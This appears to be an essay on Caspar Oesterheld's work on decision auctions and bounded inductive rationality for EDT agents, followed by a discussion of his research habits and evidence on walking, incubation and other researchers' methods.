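Oesterheld couldn't use the randomised scheme for an EDT agent, but he liked the formalism. He told Nguyen that a concrete formal structure is much easier to think about than the vague question of how to build an agent that behaves in a certain way. The paper also contained a more promising setting, in which the company asks a single expert to recommend an option and doesn't have to randomise. Oesterheld and Conitzer set out to work out what the company could learn from the expert besides the best option, a question they note Chen and colleagues hadn't answered.

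### What an expert can be paid to reveal

Their answer is that the company can give the expert a strict incentive to reveal the best option and how well it will turn out on average, but in general it can't do the same for anything more about the outcome. If it also rewarded accurate forecasts of other details, the expert would favour predictable options over good ones. Oesterheld and Conitzer show this with a standard accuracy score. Suppose the best option has four equally likely outcomes, while a bad one is certain to fail. An honest forecast earns 1/4 of a point on average for the best option and a full point for the bad one, so the expert recommends the bad one.

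The schemes that work amount to selling the expert shares in the project at rising prices. Suppose the first share costs 1, the second 2, the third 3 and so on, and each pays what the project turns out to be worth. An expert who knows of an option worth 6.5 on average buys six shares, which cost 21 and pay 39 on average, for a gain of 18. If he recommended an option worth 4.5, he would buy four shares and gain only 8. So he recommends the better option, and the number of shares he buys shows roughly what he thinks it is worth.

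When there are several experts, none of them can be allowed to profit from the project's failure, so the company can't let anyone bet against it. This rules out the rich trader's trick, but it also limits how the company can reward experts. An ordinary prediction market rewards people for how far they move the forecast towards the truth. Oesterheld and Conitzer prove that a company making a decision can't do this in general, and may have to pay experts whose information turns out to be useless.

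In a decision auction, experts bid for the right to make the decision. The highest bidder chooses the act, pays their bid, and receives a payment equal to the value of the result. Suppose Ann knows of an act worth 6 on average and Ben knows of one worth 4.

| Ann's bid | Ben's bid | Winner pays | Winner receives on average | Winner's gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 3 | Ann pays 5 | 6 | 1 |
| 5 | 9 | Ben pays 9 | 4 | −5 |

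Ben can't gain by disparaging Ann's act, because the auction doesn't accept bids against an act. He can stop her only by outbidding her, and then he has to pay for his promise. Ann has a reason to bid a little below 6, but if she bids too low, she loses to Ben. The auction therefore tests the forecast that decided the company's choice, and the company doesn't have to choose at random.

The auction always follows the most optimistic bidder. *Joint Scoring Rules* (2024) uses the same kind of optimism to get more information from experts. Two or more experts compete for a fixed total reward, and the principal believes the most favourable forecast. In equilibrium, the principal then always chooses the best act. Othman and Sandholm had shown that this is impossible with a single expert under comparable rules.

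### From experts to hypotheses

Ben's promise still wins once, and the company gets the worse act, but over many decisions he would run out of money. *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality* (Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer, 2023) applies this to the original question about agents. It replaces the experts with hypotheses, computer programs that recommend an act for each decision and promise a reward between 0 and 1. The agent holds an auction among them for each decision. The winner pays the reward it promised and receives the actual reward, and no hypothesis can bid more than it has. A hypothesis that promises 0.9 and delivers 0.4 loses 0.5 every time it wins, so it soon can't outbid one that accurately promises 0.6.

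A good hypothesis might go broke through bad luck, so each hypothesis also gets a small allowance. In round *n*, for example, hypothesis number *i* could receive 1/(*n* × *i*²). Each hypothesis's total allowance grows without limit, so it can always be tested again. But the total the agent hands out per round shrinks towards zero, which limits how much overpromising the allowances can fund.

This solves the problem of the $5 and the $10. A hypothesis that recommends taking the $10 and predicts a payoff of $10 is right whenever the agent follows it, so the agent can reject it only a finite number of times. Oesterheld and colleagues also consider a choice between an option that pays 0.5 for certain and one that pays 1 if the agent's program chooses the first option and 0 otherwise. If a perfect reasoner knew it would take the first option, it would conclude that the second was worth 1 and switch,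 contradicting what it knew. Their agent learns that it gets 0 whenever it takes the second option and settles on the first, without ever considering what an untaken option would have paid.

An agent that judges acts only by what happens when it takes them generally acts in line with EDT. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that two such agents can learn to cooperate in the prisoner's dilemma, even though each cares only about its reward in the current round. Other outcomes are also possible.

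The theory's guarantees hold only in the long run, and the agent will eventually test a hypothesis that predicts great rewards from a disastrous act, so part of the objection to random exploration still applies. Unlike random exploration, though, these tests result from the agent's ordinary way of choosing, which an opponent may be able to predict. Oesterheld and his co-authors leave open whether anyone can use the theory to build better real systems.

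### An accident and a plan

Nguyen's steps make this route look tidier than it can have been, and they leave out any approach that failed. But the papers support the main links. Oesterheld and Conitzer discuss the randomised scheme at length and explain why they wanted to avoid it, and Oesterheld and colleagues name logical induction as one of their inspirations. The route was also slow. The 2023 theory came seven years after *Logical Induction*, although Oesterheld was working on other things too.

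The borrowed formalism supplied a concrete problem as well as notation. It replaced the goal "build an EDT agent", which leaves a researcher unsure what to try, with "find a payment scheme that gets an honest recommendation without randomising", which has a provable answer. Oesterheld could tell that the translation was good because the two fields had independently run into the same obstacle, one with the $5 and the $10 and the other with solar and wind. Checking for a shared obstacle is useful before borrowing any framework, because if the main difficulty in your problem has no counterpart in the other field, that field's methods will probably solve something else.

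Borrowing a framework also means accepting its assumptions. A company can measure its profits and pay an expert accordingly, but an agent with complicated goals may find it hard to put a number on how well things went, and decision auctions don't work without that number. The framework was also fairly close to Oesterheld's own field. Nguyen notes that all the papers he drew on for this work appeared in computer science venues, even those she thinks of as economics. Chen is a computer science professor who also studied economics.

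ECL offers less to imitate, since nobody can schedule the right call at the right moment. Wide reading makes such accidents more likely, but Oesterheld's example suggests that it also helps to keep thinking about a conversation the next day, as he did while the other ideas were fresh in his mind. He credits ECL to his habit of asking whether one problem is a version of another, and the same habit appears in his search for decision auctions. He saw distant civilisations as players in Hofstadter's game when working on ECL, and an agent's own hypotheses as experts competing for a fee when working on decision auctions.

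## How does Oesterheld choose questions and spend his working time?

As a teenager, Oesterheld was already replacing problems with more general ones. He wanted to become a physicist because he saw physics as the most fundamental science. Physics uses mathematics, so he took a linear algebra course at the University of Hamburg. The course began, unusually, with the Zermelo–Fraenkel axioms, a short list of assumptions about sets from which mathematicians can derive nearly all of mathematics.

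He realised that someone could use these axioms to write a program that finds every provable theorem. The program could go through all possible strings of symbols, shortest first, and check whether each one is a valid proof. This would be slow because, with 50 symbols, there are about 10¹⁷⁰ strings that are 100 symbols long, and most interesting proofs are longer. Still, he thought one would "just" have to make the program fast, and he wondered why anyone would prove theorems themselves if they could automate the job.

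This led him to read about AI more widely. In late 2009 or early 2010, when he was 15, he tried to work out the most useful thing he could do with his life, and his best guess was to create superhuman AI for the good of society. He had also been thinking a lot about global warming. He no longer remembers why he preferred AI, but he guesses that fewer people were working on it or that it suited his abilities better. He gave mathematics a lower priority and chose a computer science degree at a university with many AI researchers. Within AI, he concentrated on what seemed most useful for building general intelligence, such as neural networks and cognitive science. He left out automated theorem proving, which had drawn him into the field.

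Oesterheld turned to safety later, after finding articles by Yudkowsky, who had also wanted to build such an AI before he started worrying about it. Oesterheld thinks recognizing that safety is a priority is harder than recognizing that AI matters, and he says others had done the harder part for him. Nguyen adds that a few other people in AI safety had also picked out AI on their own, so his choice was neither unique nor decisive for the field.

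### Acting on a half-right intuition

Looking back in *How to do conceptual research*, Oesterheld writes that "this seems like a big deal" intuitions often drove him, and that they were partly wrong but tracked the truth to some extent. He lists several problems with his case for automated theorem proving: it doesn't explain why theorems matter or whether someone else would have automated the proofs anyway, and it may be impossible to automate them without first building a general AI. But his argument that a machine that does a kind of thinking is worth more than one more person who does it doesn't depend on theorems, and it works at least as well for AI in general.

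He concedes that he could perhaps have noticed his naivety at the time, but he is sure that acting on his views was better than discarding them. That seems right in his case, partly because his mistakes did little harm. At 15, he acted on his intuitions by reading books and choosing courses, and what he learned stayed useful when his goal changed. His plan to create superhuman AI was more seriously flawed because it left out the danger. An adult with the money and skill to carry it out could have done a lot of damage before reading the counterarguments.

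In *My research process* (2025), Neel Nanda gives similar advice to people who study the inner workings of AI models by experiment. He observes that researchers usually become confident in their intuitions long before those intuitions are good. He doesn't mind this in beginners, since confidence keeps them working and they learn from ideas that fail, but he wants them to write down in advance what they expect to happen and why. Oesterheld doesn't mention keeping such a record. One from 2010 would have shown how often his "big deal" feelings led nowhere.

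### Curiosity, goals and publishing

Oesterheld also thinks it was important to ask explicitly about impact at various points instead of just following his curiosity. In his early days at CLR, he spent a fair amount of time on what Nguyen's notes call "random readings". For some of his projects, the clearest purpose was that they might help people understand things better and so make better decisions. He now expects advanced AI sooner than he used to, and he cares more about short, concrete paths to impact. Background research that takes eight years to influence anyone is too late if the important decisions come in five.

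His own record gives mixed evidence on how much to favor concrete goals. Decision auctions came from a practical goal, but ECL came from a conversation and some fairly broad reading, and it would have been hard to describe a short path to impact for either beforehand. The case for concrete goals therefore depends more on how much time is left than on where his best ideas came from.

Academia complicates the choice further because Oesterheld has to do a lot of work aimed at publication, and that research is sometimes only intellectually interesting. So a researcher can be disciplined about goals and still spend months on something that neither matters much nor satisfies their own curiosity.

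### The working day

Oesterheld says his research involves, in no particular order, reading, talking with other people, talking to himself, scribbling on paper, and taking walks to think. He also includes some kinds of writing, where he finds himself thinking "is this actually true?" or "maybe this works?" Sometimes an idea comes to him while he is watching a film, and it can be quite specific, such as suddenly realising that one step in a proof sketch is wrong.

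He doesn't say how much time each activity takes or which of them produces the most. Nor does he describe a routine.

The film is an example of what he and Nguyen call research immersion, which means having a research question on one's mind outside working hours. On most days, Oesterheld's questions stay at the back of his mind after work, which he compares to having a song very mildly stuck in your head. As long as he isn't doing anything distracting, some research is passively on his mind for perhaps 25 per cent of his free evening time.

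Oesterheld occasionally becomes obsessed with a question. For a day or several days, he can't stop thinking about it and finds it difficult to do anything else, including other work. It often feels bad if he doesn't seem to be making progress. These obsessions arise especially with fairly well-defined technical questions, even unimportant ones, so being obsessed with a question is poor evidence that it is worth the time.

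Oesterheld isn't sure how much immersion matters, though he knows people who think it's necessary for good research. One argument for it is that part of research is coming up with ideas, and people may come up with different ideas in different states of mind.

### Evidence on walks and evenings off

Psychologists have studied parts of this. In *When the Muses Strike*, Gable, Hopper and Schooler (2019) surveyed theoretical physicists and professional writers every night, 98 people for two weeks in the first study and 87 for one week in the second. Each night, participants described their most important creative idea of the day, if they had one, and what they had been doing and thinking about when it came. About a fifth of the ideas came while people were doing something unrelated to work and thinking about something other than the problem. Months later, participants rated these ideas as no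 less creative or important than the rest.

Such ideas were more common when people were stuck. In the first study, 26 per cent of ideas about a stalled problem came this way, compared with 14 per cent of ideas about a problem that was going steadily. In the second study, the figures were 20 and 9 per cent. This fits Oesterheld's film and modestly supports keeping a hard question in mind for a while.

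But the overall figure of a fifth is probably too high for people like him. Only 19 per cent of the physicists' ideas in the first study, and 12 per cent in the second, came during activities unrelated to work, so the share that came while they were also thinking about something else can't have been higher. People also spend many hours away from their problems. If someone spent equal time on and away from a problem and had a fifth of their ideas while away from it, they would still have four times as many ideas per hour while working on it. The physicists' diaries also don't show whether people who keep their research in mind all evening do better than people who stop thinking about it.

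*The impact of walking on creative thinking* (Thabane, Arora and colleagues, 2026) combined 23 studies with 1,036 participants, mostly students. In a typical experiment, some people walked indoors for a few minutes while others sat, and all of them tried to think of unusual uses for ordinary objects. Walking improved the originality of their ideas by 0.93 standard deviations. In the randomised studies alone, the improvement was 0.82 (95 per cent confidence interval 0.35 to 1.28), which means the average walker did better than about 79 per cent of the people who sat.

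That is a large effect, but there are reasons to expect a smaller one in practice. Results varied widely between studies, and many of the positive ones came from a single researcher. Thabane and colleagues found no clear effect of walking on tasks with one correct answer, though they had only six small studies. Conceptual researchers need to notice which of their ideas are wrong as well as come up with them, so a walk may help with only part of the job.

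Setting a problem aside for a while seems to help less. Liu, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Exploration of impact of incubation on creativity*, combined 195 results from 52 studies and found an average benefit of 0.39 standard deviations. Sio and Ormerod's earlier analysis of 117 studies, summarised in *Incubation and Intuition in Creative Problem Solving*, put it at 0.29. Sio and Ormerod also found that breaks helped more when people did something undemanding during them, which would match Oesterheld's remark that his background thinking depends on not being distracted. However, Liu and colleagues found that how demanding the break was made no difference.

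All these experiments used small puzzles, such as asking students to think of new uses for a brick after eight minutes on a treadmill. The results may not apply to someone who has been stuck on bargaining for a year.

### Two other researchers' methods

In *How to do theoretical research, a personal perspective*, Mark Xu (2022) describes a kind of alignment theory in which the researcher wants an algorithm that behaves well in every situation. The researcher first decides what should happen in a few realistic cases, then works out what that means in cases simple enough to solve by hand. The researcher then proposes an algorithm that gets the simple cases right and looks for a case where it fails.

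In one of Xu's examples, two cameras are pointed at a diamond. Each camera shows the diamond if it is there, or if someone has hacked that camera. An algorithm that reports the diamond as present whenever both cameras show it will fail, because a thief can hack both. If any hack affects both cameras in the same way, then a hack has exactly the same effect on what they show as the diamond being there, so no algorithm can tell the two apart within this model. Xu then asks what the model has left out that would make the real problem solvable.

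Oesterheld and Xu both find it easier to think about something with a precise structure. Xu also quotes the mathematician Terence Tao's account of how people solve major problems, a process that can take decades. At one stage they notice that a special case resembles a problem in another field, read that field's literature, and adapt its method. Oesterheld did much the same when he went from logical induction to prediction markets.

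Oesterheld thinks it can be normal to go over the same reasoning for months or years, whereas Xu starts to worry after about three days on one step. Xu expects every few days or weeks of work to produce concrete examples or algorithms, and doesn't count a feeling of understanding the problem better. Xu also considers unguided exploration seldom useful and recommends avoiding "things that smell like philosophy at great cost", though not at any cost.

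One reader told Xu that this advice would have kept Darwin off the *Beagle*, where he spent five years looking at whatever interested him. The reader added that after Darwin accepted that species change, he spent about a year and a half wondering how. He had one main insight a few months in, then little to show until the answer came to him in a carriage. The example shows that slow, open-ended work can succeed. But the reader picked Darwin because his work succeeded, and such arguments leave out the naturalists who came home from long voyages without important discoveries.

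Nanda is even more impatient. He tells researchers to run quick and dirty experiments first, to ask how they could most quickly find out that an idea is doomed, and to check at least daily that they are working on the most important thing. Much of this advice depends on being able to run experiments. An interpretability researcher can often test a guess on a small model the same afternoon, but Oesterheld has no comparable test for a guess about how AIs should bargain.

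Xu doesn't have experiments either, but Oesterheld and Xu disagree because Xu's questions come with a definition of failure. A single bad case is enough to show that an algorithm fails, whereas nobody could say what would refute an answer to "how should two factions with powerful AI bargain?" until someone had built a model of it. Once Oesterheld had a model, as he did with payments to experts, he could look for counterexamples and proofs in much the way Xu recommends. Long feedback loops are therefore easier to defend before there is a model than after.

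Experiments also help less with choosing a question than with answering one. Nanda says it can take months or even years to learn whether a research problem was a good choice, and suggests relying on mentors in the meantime. *A model of research skill*, which draws on interviews with several machine-learning researchers, including Nanda, estimates that feedback from an experienced colleague is roughly 7,000 times faster than feedback from a big experiment, because the colleague can comment on ten ideas in an hour while the experiment might take a month. It infers that mentors are most valuable where other feedback is worst. By that reasoning, talking with others should be among the most valuable things on Oesterheld's list, although in conceptual research the experienced colleague can't check the answer either.

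### How much one case can prove

Nguyen chose Oesterheld because she admired some of his ideas, so the interview alone can't show whether walks, immersion, random reading or big-deal intuitions helped him have them. Suppose that 80 out of 100 conceptual researchers take walks to think, that walking makes no difference, and that five of the 100 have an important idea. About four of those five will be walkers, so anyone who interviews only those five will hear a lot about walks. To find out whether the walks helped, an interviewer would also have to talk to the other 95.

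The other difficulty is that people may misremember how they made a discovery. The psychologist Kevin Dunbar spent two years taping laboratory meetings at two North American universities to study how scientists make discoveries. Scientists often credit pure chance, and Dunbar told a conference that there was some truth in this but also "a large myth", according to Times Higher Education. He found that discoveries usually came from collaboration and painstaking logic. Nguyen writes that Oesterheld came up with surrogate goals and ECL "more or less by accident", but there are no tapes of the earlier conversations and walks to check this against.

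Historians of science have the same problem. Holmes, in *Historians and Contemporary Scientific Biography*, finds that scientists tend to answer questions by repeating what they have already written, so an interviewer must know the written record to get beyond it. He preferred to reconstruct discoveries day by day, from laboratory notebooks where he could. According to Times Higher Education's *In search of that Eureka moment*, he thought this could correct the illusion that research moves logically towards an inevitable result. Parts of Oesterheld's story have some written support, such as Baumann's acknowledgement from 2017. The figure of 25 per cent of his evenings has none, and is best read as "a noticeable minority of the time".

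Oesterheld's account is more believable because he admits things that someone trying to look good would have left out. He says when he has forgotten his reasons, calls his younger self naive, and reports that he spent too long on technical sub-questions.

A single case can also refute a rule that is supposed to hold for everyone. Oesterheld had the idea for ECL before he had researched decision theory in any depth, so deep expertise isn't always necessary for an important idea. He came up with surrogate goals while following a line of thought he had been through many times, so a line of thought can still produce an idea after a long stretch without visible progress. To start to find out how often such things happen, someone could ask a few dozen conceptual researchers to keep nightly diaries, as the physicists did. Colleagues could then rate the ideas a year later without knowing where each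 one came from.
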